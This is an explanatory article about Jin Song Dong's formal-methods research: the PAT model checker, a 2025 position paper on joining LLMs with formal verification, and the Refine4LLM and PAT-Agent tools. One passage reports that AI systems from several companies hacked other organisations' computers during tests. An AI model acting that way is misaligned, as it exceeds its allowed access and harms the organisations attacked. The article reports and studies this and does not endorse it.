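# Jin Song Dong on formal methods as a route to trustworthy AI

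## Jin Song Dong, model checking and PAT

Jin Song Dong is a professor of computer science at the National University of Singapore (NUS). He works on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for describing a system exactly and proving or checking that it has stated properties. Dong argues that people can trust AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own, only if developers combine the large language models (LLMs) inside them with formal methods. LLMs are AI models trained on text that generate text and program code. He and eight co-authors make this argument in a 2025 position paper, "Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of LLM with Formal Methods".

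### From specification languages to trusted AI

Dong studied software engineering at the University of Queensland and received his doctorate there in 1995, with a thesis on formal models of object-oriented systems. He then spent three years at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and joined the National University of Singapore (NUS) in 1998, where he became a full professor in 2016, according to his NUS curriculum vitae.

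Dong's early work was on languages for writing specifications. With Brendan Mahony he created Timed Communicating Object Z (TCOZ), which they presented in 1998. It combines Object-Z, a language for describing a system's data, with Timed CSP, a language for describing how processes communicate over time. An engineer can describe almost anything about a system in a language this rich, but the National University of Singapore's *Formal specification and model checking* explains that it is extremely difficult to build tools that reason about such descriptions automatically. The popular automatic checkers of the time worked on restrictive languages made for special domains. In much of his later career, Dong has tried to combine rich specification languages with automatic checking.

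For part of this period he was also affiliated with Griffith University in Queensland, though his NUS pages do not list this. Griffith University's *We tackling big issues through harnessing technology research grants* lists him on five grants between 2017 and 2019, three of them from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. *GRAVITAS* (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2019), a paper on planning for underwater vehicles, lists both affiliations and a Griffith e-mail address for him. *Silas* (Bride, Hóu and colleagues, 2019), a preprint from the same month on a machine-learning tool, lists only NUS. These sources show that he was at Griffith from 2017 to 2019, alongside his Singapore post, but not when the affiliation began or ended.

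Dong's interest in trust predates the current language models. He gave a keynote called "Decision Making via Model Checking" in 2018 and one called "Trusted Decision Making and Dependable Intelligence" in 2019. By January 2024 he was using the title "Trusted AI and Reasoning beyond ChatGPT".

### States, properties and counterexamples

A specification states exactly what a system must do or must never do. "The program should be reliable" is too vague to be a specification. "The two processes never block each other permanently" is close, and becomes one once someone defines what a process is, which steps it can take and what blocking means. A property is a single such requirement, which a system either has or lacks.

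To check a system, an engineer describes it as a collection of states, each a snapshot of everything that affects what can happen next. In *PAT-Agent*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write this description as ⟨S, Act, →, s₀⟩, where S is the set of states, Act the set of observable events, → the relation that links one state to the next, and s₀ the starting state. Model checking is an automatic search through the states reachable from s₀ to see whether a property holds. If it fails, the model checker can return a counterexample, a sequence of steps leading to the violation.

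A very small system is enough to see this work. Two processes, P and Q, share two locks, A and B. Each process needs both locks to do its job, and afterwards releases both together. P takes A first and then B. Q takes B first and then A. The system can reach six states:

| State | P holds | Q holds | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | nothing | nothing | P takes A (to 2); Q takes B (to 4) |
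| 2 | A | nothing | P takes B (to 3); Q takes B (to 6) |
| 3 | A and B | nothing | P releases both (to 1) |
| 4 | nothing | B | Q takes A (to 5); P takes A (to 6) |
| 5 | nothing | A and B | Q releases both (to 1) |
| 6 | A | B | none |

State 6 is a deadlock because P waits for B, Q waits for A, and neither releases what it holds. In the two-step counterexample, P takes A and then Q takes B.

If both processes take A first, five states remain: both locks free, P with A, P with both, Q with A, and Q with both. A process that has A can always take B, because the other process cannot take B without first taking A. A process with both locks can release them. Every state has a possible next step, so the repaired system has no deadlock.

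Testing might have missed the original fault. A test executes only some runs of a program, and if P usually releases both locks before Q tries to take either, ten thousand runs can miss state 6. The model checker visits state 6 however unlikely it is. But it searches a model, so its result covers only the two processes, the two locks and the order of steps that the engineer wrote down. If the real program takes its locks in another order, the result does not apply to it. In *Developing Model Checkers Using PAT*, Liu, Sun and Dong therefore describe model checking as complementary to simulation and testing.

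Theorem proving goes further than either because a proof can cover systems of every size. Suppose there are any number of processes and locks, and every process takes its locks in one agreed order and releases them all when it has finished. Of the locks currently held, one comes latest in the order. If the process holding it needs another lock, that lock comes later still, so nobody holds it and the process can proceed. If the process needs no more locks, it can finish. If no process holds a lock, any of them can start. The system therefore cannot deadlock, however many processes it has. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is software that checks every step of a formal proof like this one. A person or program still has to find the steps, whereas a model checker needs only the model and the property.

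### The Process Analysis Toolkit

Dong's best-known tool is a model checker, the Process Analysis Toolkit (PAT). He built it with Jun Sun and Yang Liu, who completed doctorates under him in 2006 and 2010. Liu, Sun and Dong (2008) recount in *An Analyzer for Extended Compositional Process Algebras* that the project grew out of a question about fairness.

The repaired lock system cannot deadlock, but P can keep taking A, taking B and releasing both while Q never gets a turn. Whether this is a real fault depends on what we assume about how the scheduler chooses who moves next. Under weak fairness, a step that stays possible without interruption must eventually happen. Q can still wait forever under this assumption, because its first step becomes impossible every time P takes A. Strong fairness requires any step that becomes possible again and again to happen eventually, so Q gets its turn. Many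 useful properties are true only under some fairness assumption, and Liu and colleagues found existing tools weak at expressing such assumptions. PAT lets the user attach fairness to individual events.

Users write their models in CSP#, which combines communicating processes with ordinary program statements. The first half comes from Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a notation by the computer scientist Tony Hoare in which processes run side by side and synchronise on events. The second half supplies variables, arrays, conditions and loops, the things programmers already know. The original lock system, with three questions about it, comes to a dozen short lines:

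```
var a = 0;
var b = 0;
P() = [a == 0] pTakesA{a = 1;} -> [b == 0] pTakesB{b = 1;}
      -> pReleases{a = 0; b = 0;} -> P();
Q() = [b == 0] qTakesB{b = 1;} -> [a == 0] qTakesA{a = 1;}
      -> qReleases{a = 0; b = 0;} -> Q();
System() = P() ||| Q();
#define allTaken (a == 1 && b == 1);
#assert System() deadlockfree;
#assert System() reaches allTaken;
#assert System() |= []<> qReleases;
```

An event can occur only if the condition in square brackets before it is true, and the statements in braces then change the variables. The symbol `|||` runs the two processes side by side.

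The three assertions at the end illustrate PAT's three main kinds of check. The first is that every reachable state has a next step, which is false because of state 6. The second is that the system can reach a state satisfying some condition, here that both locks are taken. It can do so in two steps. The third is a formula of linear temporal logic, a notation for claims about whole runs of a system. `[]` means "always" and `<>` means "eventually", so the formula requires that, at every point in every run, Q will later finish its work and release the locks. Both the deadlock and the endless loop in which only P gets served violate this requirement. Counterexamples to this third kind of property are often loops, and PAT looks for them with a different algorithm from the one it uses to find a single bad state, according to the National University of Singapore's *Process Analysis Toolkit (PAT)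 3.5 Help*. The user can then replay the counterexample step by step in a simulator.

A reachability check, which engineers usually run in the hope of finding no path to a bad state, can also produce plans. In their work on underwater vehicles, Bride and colleagues used PAT to look for a path to a state in which the vehicle has surveyed its assigned areas and arrived at the point where a ship will collect it. If PAT finds such a path, it returns it as the plan. A breadth-first search, which examines all one-step paths before any two-step path and so on, yields the shortest plan. The user can also ask for the plan with the smallest penalty. When a new goal turns up in mid-mission, the user can run the same check to see whether it conflicts with the vehicle's existing goals. The method is attractive because ordinary planning software usually searches by rules of thumb, which can miss cases.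 Bride and colleagues demonstrated it on a simulated mission of the REMUS-100, a torpedo-shaped survey vehicle, so the evidence does not yet cover performance in the water. They also wrote out the definitions behind the planner in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

Zuo and colleagues mention more conventional uses in industrial protocols, real-time controllers and cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. PAT is also a kit for building further model checkers. In 2011 it had checkers for eleven languages, covering areas such as web services, sensor networks and security protocols, according to *Build Your Own Model Checker in One Month*, Formal Methods Europe's notice for a tutorial that Dong, Sun and Liu gave that year. Dong, who coaches tennis, has also used PAT to analyse tennis strategy with Markov decision processes, models in which each choice leads to several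 outcomes with given probabilities. His National University of Singapore staff page describes this work as "beating the world's best" but gives no figures.

The tutorial notice listed more than 1,100 registered users of PAT, and Dong's own page now lists thousands, from over 150 countries. These numbers suggest wide interest, but people who registered may not have verified anything with the tool.

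### The growth in the number of states

The lock example has six states, but real systems have far more. If one component has *k* states, *n* such components side by side can have up to *kⁿ*. Researchers call this growth state space explosion, and every model checker has to handle it.

In *Model Checking CSP Revisited*, Sun, Liu and Dong reported early measurements of PAT on the dining philosophers, a textbook problem in which philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. With two philosophers it is the lock problem again, since each can pick up one fork and then nobody eats. They used PAT to check refinement, meaning whether a model of an implementation can produce any sequence of events that the specification rules out. PAT took 0.28 seconds with five philosophers, 14 seconds with eight and 430 seconds with ten, and it produced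 no result with twelve. The practical limit was about ten million states. These tests ran on a 2008 computer with one gigabyte of memory, but between eight and ten philosophers the time rose more than fivefold with each one added. At that rate, a machine a hundred times faster would manage fewer than three more.

Cleverer search helps much more. If two events do not affect each other, their order often makes no difference to the property, and the checker can explore one order and skip the other. For *n* independent one-step events, this can cut the search from 2ⁿ states to *n* + 1. This technique, called partial order reduction, did little for the philosophers as Sun and colleagues had modelled them, but it helped a great deal with another standard problem, in which readers and writers share data. PAT handled 200 of them in 78 seconds, while FDR, the established checker for CSP, took 81 seconds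 for 16 and produced no result for 18. FDR was faster on the philosophers, handling twelve in a third of a second, because it builds the system piece by piece and compresses each piece as it goes. The size of system that model checking can handle therefore depends on the structure of the problem and on whether the tool has a technique that suits it.

Model checking also depends on the person who writes the model, who must leave out enough detail to keep the search manageable without leaving out the fault. Zuo and colleagues say that building a correct model still takes expertise, so their system, PAT-Agent, has language models write the PAT code.

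### The Singapore setting

Jun Sun is now a professor at Singapore Management University, where he co-directs a research centre for intelligent software engineering. He still publishes with Dong and co-authored the 2025 position paper.

Abhik Roychoudhury, a colleague in Dong's department at the National University of Singapore (NUS), is working on the same problem. He and Cristian Cadar of Imperial College London lead a four-year, S$10 million programme called AI for Program Reasoning, which includes researchers from Singapore Management University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and ETH Zürich. Dong is not named in the NUS press release, but the programme's aims are close to his. It aims to develop AI-generated tools for checking code, language models whose reasoning about code is easy to verify, and automatic generation of specifications and proofs for software as large as the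 Linux operating system. Roychoudhury says proofs of correctness have remained rare because most software has no specification of exactly what it is supposed to do. He thinks AI agents that can reason about both text and code have a real chance of extracting these specifications.

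## The argument for joining language models to formal methods

Dong's case appears most fully in *Position: Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (2025), a twelve-author paper by Zhang, Cai and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The argument has four premises: LLMs by their nature produce plausible falsehoods; high-stakes uses need guarantees against this; formal methods can supply guarantees but are too hard to learn and too inflexible for everyday use; and a combination can keep the adaptability of LLMs and the rigour of formal methods. The authors conclude that integration is "necessary" for trustworthy agents, a much stronger claim than that it is useful.

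### The hallucination theorem

A language model hallucinates when it produces false output that looks plausible. In the draft they submitted for review, Zhang and colleagues attribute hallucination to training, in which a model learns to produce likely text, which is not always true. They add that hallucination is mathematically inevitable, citing a 2024 theorem by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli.

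The proof is a diagonal argument. Take any list of models that a computer could generate, M₁, M₂, M₃, …, and number all possible questions q₁, q₂, q₃, …. Choose the "true" answers so that the answer to q₁ differs from what M₁ outputs, the answer to q₂ differs from what M₂ outputs, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question, even though a computer could work out all the true answers.

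The theorem does not establish how often errors occur on the questions people actually ask. It is consistent with a model that errs once in ten answers and with one that errs once in a billion. Its argument uses no fact about neural networks, so it applies to any program that always returns an answer, including an LLM joined to a model checker. The checker is useful because it lets the combined system withhold an answer it cannot confirm, but the theorem does not show that formal methods in particular are the remedy. Everyday experience of models making mistakes supports the premise better, and then it matters how frequent the mistakes are and how serious they are.

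### High stakes and guarantees

The cases Zhang and colleagues cite to show the stakes include a US lawyer who used ChatGPT for case research and a lawsuit by a mother whose teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot. Neither is an obvious job for formal methods. Looking up the lawyer's citations in a legal database would have exposed the invented ones. Nobody has an exact specification of a safe conversation with a distressed teenager, so a checker would have had nothing to check the chatbot against. Elsewhere in the draft, Zhang and colleagues themselves list the lack of formal specifications among the reasons LLMs are so hard to verify.

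Their examples from software are stronger. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and it comes with a proof that the translation is correct. seL4 is the core of an operating system, with proofs that it is secure and behaves correctly. Engineers can say exactly what such programs should do, and a single fault can undermine everything that depends on them.

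Roychoudhury, Pasareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Software Engineers*, instead use human-driven software engineering as the standard. They argue that AI software engineers need to earn at least as much trust as it has established, and possibly more. Human engineers earn most of that trust through tests, code review and a record of past work, without proofs. High stakes therefore call for strong evidence, of which proof is only one kind.

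### The falling cost of proof

The premise that formal methods are too demanding to use on their own was easy to accept in 2025. Zhang and colleagues explain in the draft that exhaustive search becomes impractical for large systems, and that specifications and proofs take much expert labour. They add that some aspects of a system can't be fully formalised, particularly when its surroundings are unpredictable.

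Formal verification now takes much less human labour. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and the formal-methods company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. By November, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thought it hard to dispute that AI had made formal verification mainstream.

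This supports the position paper, because an LLM did the proof work that had required so much human labour. It does much less to address the rigidity of formal methods. Making proofs easier doesn't turn the question of whether an agent has understood what its user wanted into a definite mathematical one, like the question of what a compiled program does with its memory.

### Help in both directions

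The paper's lay summary stresses that LLMs and formal tools must help each other, with LLMs making the tools easier to use and the tools making LLMs more reliable.

LLMs can help formal tools with autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal specification, model or proof. In the draft, Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that turns a textbook proof into one a computer can check. The agent writes an outline with gaps where the textbook skips a step, and sends the missing algebra to a computer algebra system, which reliably calculates with symbols. It then combines the pieces and returns to any remaining gaps.

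An LLM can also find useful facts for a proof. Sledgehammer, a tool for the proof assistant Isabelle, typically selects about 1,000 previously proved results out of tens of thousands before it searches for a proof. Zhang and colleagues suggest having an LLM describe each result in plain language, so that an agent can search the descriptions by meaning. They also want the agent to record the purpose of each proof step, so that if a step fails, the agent or a person can look for another way to achieve that purpose.

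In their most concrete example, they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI LLM from 2024, to model a car in which nobody can lock the key inside. Its model allowed the owner to leave the key in a car that was already locked. PAT returned a counterexample, which the LLM used to add the condition that the door must be open. The corrected model passed the check. PAT could find the fault only because someone had asked whether the key could be locked inside.

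In the other direction, formal tools can do the reasoning that LLMs do unreliably. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be satisfied at once. If a user wants Ana's meeting before Ben's, Ben's before Chloe's and Chloe's before Ana's, an LLM might still produce a timetable. A solver will report that none exists, provided the LLM has translated the three conditions correctly. To catch bad translations, Zhang and colleagues propose having several LLMs criticise one another's formulas, using automatic tests to compare the formulas with the original text, and having the LLM revise them in response. They also propose using logic to generate factual test questions for LLMs, and using runtime verification, which checks a system's behaviour against formal rules while it runs.

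They then join these parts into a pipeline. An LLM translates the user's requirements into formal ones, which a model checker examines. A theorem prover, supported by SMT solvers, proves the critical properties. Testing checks for problems that the proofs don't cover, and another module monitors behaviour at runtime. The LLM revises its output in response to each tool until it produces a "verified action" that meets the user's original requirements.

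The pipeline is a design, and there are no measurements of it as a whole. Its promise about the original requirements goes too far, because the tools can only compare an action with the translated requirements. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that translations into formal language tend to be well formed but often have the wrong meaning, so a check built on them can give false assurance. The combination can therefore inherit the LLM's unreliability at the first step, translation.

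Blocking bad actions is not enough either. The same survey describes a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, in which stopping most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. For example, if an agent cancels a customer's flight and a checker then blocks the replacement booking, the customer is left without a flight even if the checker applied its rule correctly.

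### Testing and human review

Zhang and colleagues give good reasons against four alternatives: using only LLMs, only reasoning in natural language, only expert systems (older programs that apply fixed rules) or only formal methods. For example, an LLM that looks up documents gets more facts right but may still reason badly from them. An expert system typically treats as false anything it has not been told, which suits few real situations.

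But every option on this list relies *solely* on one thing. Rejecting them all shows that a trustworthy agent needs some combination, and leaves open which one. The obvious alternative to formal methods is to put an LLM's work through ordinary testing and human review, roughly as people already do with each other's code. The position paper would have to show that this falls short before it could call formal methods necessary.

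Testing falls short in some cases. If a program passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. After ten thousand passes, that limit is roughly 1 in 3,300. This is good enough for an agent that drafts meeting notes, but an agent that takes a million actions a day could still fail 300 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and an attacker will deliberately look for inputs that nobody tested. A proof covers all inputs, including rare and hostile ones, as long as the specification and the assumptions are right.

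Human review also scales poorly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, partly because agents may act in ways that people cannot fully monitor. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency similarly hopes, in its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis*, that strong enough guarantees could let AI work in areas where a person now has to oversee every step.

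The case for formal methods is strongest where failures are very damaging, rare or deliberately provoked, and where someone can say exactly what counts as a failure. Much of what agents do doesn't meet both conditions, and testing and review may be a better use of effort there. It is too strong to claim that formal methods are necessary for trustworthy agents in general.

### The computer-checked proofs of 2026

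Zhang and colleagues wrote in the draft that LLMs used alone produce plausible proof steps but lack broader strategy, which makes it hard for them to consistently outdo people at generating proofs.

Later events count against this. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude and guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, as they record in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

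AI agents have also checked long proofs by human mathematicians. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose published proof is about 15,000 pages long. The company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents working under its staff finished in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

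Whatever LLMs lacked in early 2025, they now have enough strategy to do work that had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years. But these results are also the strongest argument so far for pairing a model with a checker. Nobody can read 17 million lines of proof and vouch for each one, but Lean can check them all, regardless of whether a person or an LLM wrote them. Zhang and colleagues underestimated the models, but they were right to recommend giving them tools, feedback and the chance to try again.

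Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and experts can confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Even here, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing mathematical practice and that subject experts guide the libraries of formal definitions and results. For an agent with internet access, the equivalent of the theorem statement is a full account of what it must never do. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, points out that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked other organisations' computers during tests in the same summer that an OpenAI system produced new mathematics with checkable proofs. Taylor, who runs an AI company, wants public testing tools with built-in formal checks.

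### A sceptic's objections

In a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that advocates of formal verification in AI safety claim too much for it. He likes formal verification himself, and maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with around a million users.

He first objected that even a small LLM has billions of numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating those parameters as ideal real numbers would simplify the problem but make the result unreliable, because computers round. In standard computer arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 does not exactly equal 0.3. This objection does little to weaken Zhang and colleagues' argument, because they also think it impractical to verify an LLM exhaustively and prefer to monitor what it does.

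Some researchers propose to prove an AI system safe relative to a model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds objected that someone must still show that the model matches the world closely enough. His example was a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for people. Biologists don't know what much of human DNA does, so they couldn't write the model that such a proof would need. PAT's result about the car key has the same weakness if the model left out, say, a boot that locks separately.

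He was "broadly a fan" of using AI to write formally verified software, but denied that this could replace work on the safety of general AI systems. Machine learning will outperform hand-written software at many tasks, and people will use it for them. Building only tools that answer questions doesn't help either, because a user can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out each answer.

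Omohundro gave the proponents' reply to such doubts in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong. He agreed that understanding why formal methods have not caught on is useful, but argued that both the need for them and the technology behind them may be changing rapidly. More importantly, he and Tegmark want engineers to *design* systems so that their safety can be verified. For example, although nobody can write a procedure that decides for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, a programmer can write a loop that runs exactly ten times and prove that it stops.

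This is a good reply where engineers control the design, and the proofs about 123 libraries suggest that Omohundro was right about the technology. The reply doesn't help with the DNA machine, because nobody designed human biology to be easy to verify. Dong's programme is therefore more convincing for software than for the trustworthy agents it promises in medicine or law.

### Planning and tennis

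Dong also claims that LLMs are weak at planning and strategy analysis, which need formal reasoning. He wrote this in the abstract of *Trusted AI and Reasoning Beyond LLM*, a lecture at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology on 28 August 2025, and repeated it in an undated abstract for a talk at the University of Hong Kong. The undated abstract was probably written later, because it mentions Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025.

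The later abstract cites work from the ICLR 2025 and AAAI 2026 conferences in support of its claim about LLMs. Dong's National University of Singapore page lists no AAAI 2026 paper, and the ICLR 2025 paper it lists is *F3Set*, which is about recognising fast events in video. Such a system could supply a tennis model with data, but recognising a shot is a different task from planning one, so the citation gives the claim little support. The proofs of 2026 also count against any broad version of the claim, since an agent needs some ability to plan to produce millions of lines of connected argument.

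A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. A calculation can give assurance that a strategy is the best one, which an LLM's recommendation in prose does not. Dong models tennis in PAT as a Markov decision process, with a probability for each outcome.

Serving in tennis is a simple example, here with invented numbers. A player's hard serve lands in the service box 60% of the time and wins 75% of the points when it does. The safe serve lands in the box 90% of the time and wins 55% of those points. If the first serve misses, the player gets a second, and loses the point if that misses too.

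It is easiest to work backwards. On the second serve, the hard option wins 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% of points and the safe option wins 0.90 × 0.55 = 49.5%, so the player should choose the safe serve. A hard first serve wins 45% of points directly and misses 40% of the time, which leaves the second serve to play. Its total is 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.495 = 64.8%. The other combinations do worse:

| First serve | Second serve | Points won |
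|---|---|---|
| Hard | Safe | 64.8% |
| Hard | Hard | 63.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 54.5% |
| Safe | Hard | 54.0% |

The small gap between the top two rows grows over a game, because a game consists of several points. If the odds are the same on every point, the player wins 82.6% of service games with the best strategy and 79.5% with two hard serves.

A coach can use the same model to decide what a player should practise. If training could raise the hard serve's accuracy from 60% to 65%, the player would win 66.1% of points. Raising the safe serve's winning rate from 55% to 60% instead would give 66.6%. A full model would include returns, rallies and a particular opponent's habits, and would have far too many combinations to work out by hand.

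But the answer is only as reliable as the probabilities. An opponent who notices the safe second serve will step forward and attack it, and the 55% will fall. The example also does not show that an LLM must do badly at strategy, since an LLM with access to a computer could write this calculation itself, which would be the division of labour the position paper recommends.

### The Player Era

Dong ended the University of Hong Kong talk with a vision of the "Player Era", his name for life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In the abstract he proposes that humanity will evolve into four connected roles, the Player, the Explorer, the Co-Creator and the Gate-Keeper, in a civilisation redesigned for "meaning, creativity, and responsibility". He gives the idea only two sentences there and doesn't define the roles. Going only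 by the name, the Gate-Keeper may decide what AI systems are allowed to do, which would suit a researcher who has spent his career on specifications.

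## Generating programs and system models that can be checked

Dong and his co-authors have built two tools that put the position paper's advice into practice. In Refine4LLM, an LLM writes a program in small steps and automatic provers check each step. In PAT-Agent, LLMs write a model of a system and PAT checks the model.

### From specification to program

Cai, Hou and colleagues (2025) presented Refine4LLM in *Automated program refinement*, a paper with Dong as last author at POPL, a leading conference on programming languages. The tool rests on the refinement calculus, a set of rules for turning a specification into a program in steps, each with a condition to prove. A specification in this calculus has the form

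x : [pre, post]

The precondition, pre, is what the program may assume when it starts. The postcondition, post, is what must be true when it finishes. The program may change only the variables listed before the colon.

T refines S, written S ⊑ T, if T can safely replace S. Formally, let wp(S, P) be the weakest condition on the starting state that guarantees S will finish with P true. Then S ⊑ T means that wp(S, P) implies wp(T, P) for every P, so T can reliably achieve anything S can. Refinements chain together, and an engineer can refine one part of a program without changing the rest. A long series of small steps can therefore turn a pure specification into pure code, with each step preserving correctness.

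People used to do this by hand, which was slow and prone to error. Cai (2024), in *Trustworthy Program Generation*, a doctoral thesis that Dong supervised, describes how the tool, there called LLM4PR, shares out the work. At each step the LLM picks a rule and fills in whatever the rule leaves open:

| Rule | What the LLM proposes | What the tool does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Skip (do nothing) | nothing further | asks the provers whether pre already implies post |
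| Assignment | an expression E for x | asks the provers whether pre implies post with E in place of x |
| Sequence | a halfway condition | writes two smaller specifications, before and after halfway |
| Alternation | a test | writes one specification for each outcome of the test |
| Iteration | a test and an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout a loop | writes specifications for the loop's starting point and its body |

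Four automatic provers search for the proofs through the proof assistant Coq. If they fail, the LLM receives the error message and any counterexample, then tries again. After a set number of failures, the tool returns to the last step that worked and has the LLM try a different rule. The provers can miss a proof that exists, so the tool may reject correct code, but that is a much less serious error than accepting incorrect code.

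### The larger of two numbers

Suppose we want a program that sets m to the larger of a and b. The specification is

m : [true, m ≥ a ∧ m ≥ b ∧ (m = a ∨ m = b)]

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and a precondition of "true" means that the program can assume nothing about its inputs. The LLM might begin with the alternation rule and the test a ≥ b, which leaves two smaller specifications. One may assume a ≥ b and the other may assume a < b.

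For the first, the LLM proposes m := a. The assignment rule puts a in place of m in the postcondition, so the provers must show that

a ≥ b implies a ≥ a ∧ a ≥ b ∧ (a = a ∨ a = b)

which is true. For the second, suppose the LLM carelessly proposes m := a again. The condition is now that a < b implies a ≥ a ∧ a ≥ b ∧ (a = a ∨ a = b). This is false when a = 2 and b = 5, because 2 is not at least 5. The provers reject the step, the LLM sees the counterexample and it proposes m := b instead. That gives a < b implies b ≥ a ∧ b ≥ b ∧ (b = a ∨ b = b), which holds. The finished program is "if a ≥ b then m := a else m := b", and it is correct for every pair of numbers.

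Suppose the specification's author forgot the last part and asked only for m ≥ a ∧ m ≥ b. The program m := |a| + |b| would then pass. The absolute value |a| is never less than a, and adding |b| can't make it smaller; the same goes for b. The provers would be right to accept a program that gives 7 as the larger of 2 and 5, because 7 is at least 2 and at least 5. The original specification would have ruled this program out, since 7 is neither 2 nor 5.

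This is the specification gap, the difference between what a specification requires and what people wanted. It is easy to create one by accident. Even the full postcondition leaves a gap if the program may change a and b as well as m, because the program can then satisfy it by setting all three to zero. A careful reader will probably spot this in a one-line specification, but is much less likely to in one of a thousand lines.

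An LLM can translate a user's informal request into a formal specification, but Cai and his co-authors accept that the user must check the translation. Cai, Hou and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement*, an earlier paper on the same tool, that without a formal specification "there is no correctness to speak of".

### Loops and square roots

Loops are harder, because the provers must show both that the answer is right and that the loop will stop. Cai's main example is a program that finds the square root of a positive number N to within an error e. GPT-4 and the coding assistant Copilot both wrote programs that searched for the root between 0 and N. This fails when N is less than 1. For example, the square root of 0.25 is 0.5, which is outside that range.

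When told about the bug, GPT-4 switched to Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess. This version never finishes for N = 5, because the loop stops only when the square of the guess is 5 or less, and rounding in computer arithmetic leaves the guess at a value whose square is slightly above 5.

The refinement tool starts from the requirement that x² ≤ N and N < (x + e)². The LLM splits this in two. It satisfies the first half by setting x to 0, then writes a loop that adds e to x while (x + e)² ≤ N. This is a slow way to find a square root, but the proof is short because the first half stays true throughout and the second half is true when the loop stops. With N = 2 and e = 0.1, the loop stops at x = 1.4.

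The provers reject an equally plausible loop from the LLM, which starts at x = N + 1 and subtracts e for as long as x² > N, because the loop doesn't make progress in every case. With N = 0.01 and e = 0.6, for example, x goes from 1.01 to 0.41 to −0.19. It has skipped every value whose square is at most N, so it keeps falling and the loop never ends. The specification allows a tolerance this much larger than the answer, though few programmers would think to test one.

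The abstract of the POPL paper describes the resulting code as guaranteed correct. Cai is more careful about loops in the thesis. Showing that some quantity falls on each pass gives only partial correctness, which means that the answer is right *if* the loop stops. A quantity can fall forever without reaching its target, as 1, ½, ¼ and so on never reach zero. Rounding can also leave the loop stuck, so the tool adds a check that halts the running program with an error if the quantity stops changing, which prevents an endless loop but leaves the user without a square root.

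The tool also looks for repeated patterns in its past refinements and combines the steps of each pattern into a single new rule. For example, many refinements split the specification, assign a starting value, and then build a loop. Every new rule follows from the original ones, so it needs no extra trust. The tool also keeps a library of specifications it has already turned into code, so that it can reuse a solved part in a larger problem.

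### Testing Refine4LLM

Cai compared the tool with GPT-4 on its own and with CorC, a development environment in which a person chooses the refinement steps and a prover checks them. The problems came from CorC's examples and from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises. Cai also used EvalPlus, which has the same exercises with over 80 times as many tests on average. The experiments used a January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, according to the tool's page, *Refine4LLM*. Cai and colleagues report that the tool produced more robust code than the alternatives and reduced the time spent on refinement and verification.

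The HumanEval and EvalPlus tests make this result more informative because they are independent of the formal specification that the provers check the code against. If a specification had left out something important, as in the case of |a| + |b|, the code would pass the provers but could still fail the tests.

However, Cai reviewed every HumanEval specification by hand before the experiment. The results therefore apply when an expert has already got the specification right, which is the hardest part for an ordinary user. HumanEval exercises are also short, self-contained functions, so success on them is weak evidence of success on a program with a database, a network connection and twenty years of old code.

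Another group has tried something similar in WebCorC, a tool for the same style of programming as CorC. *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering* compares LLMs on a set of specifications and describes how the most reliable one became part of the tool. This work suggests interest in the approach but doesn't test Refine4LLM.

### How PAT-Agent builds a model

Refine4LLM produces code, but many faults come from how the parts of a system interact, as with the two processes and their locks. Zuo and colleagues, with Dong as last author, presented PAT-Agent in 2025. It produces models of such systems in PAT's language, CSP#.

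The user supplies a description in ordinary language and a list of requirements. Each requirement consists of a property and its expected result. For example, the expected result for "The car can drive with nobody inside" is "invalid".

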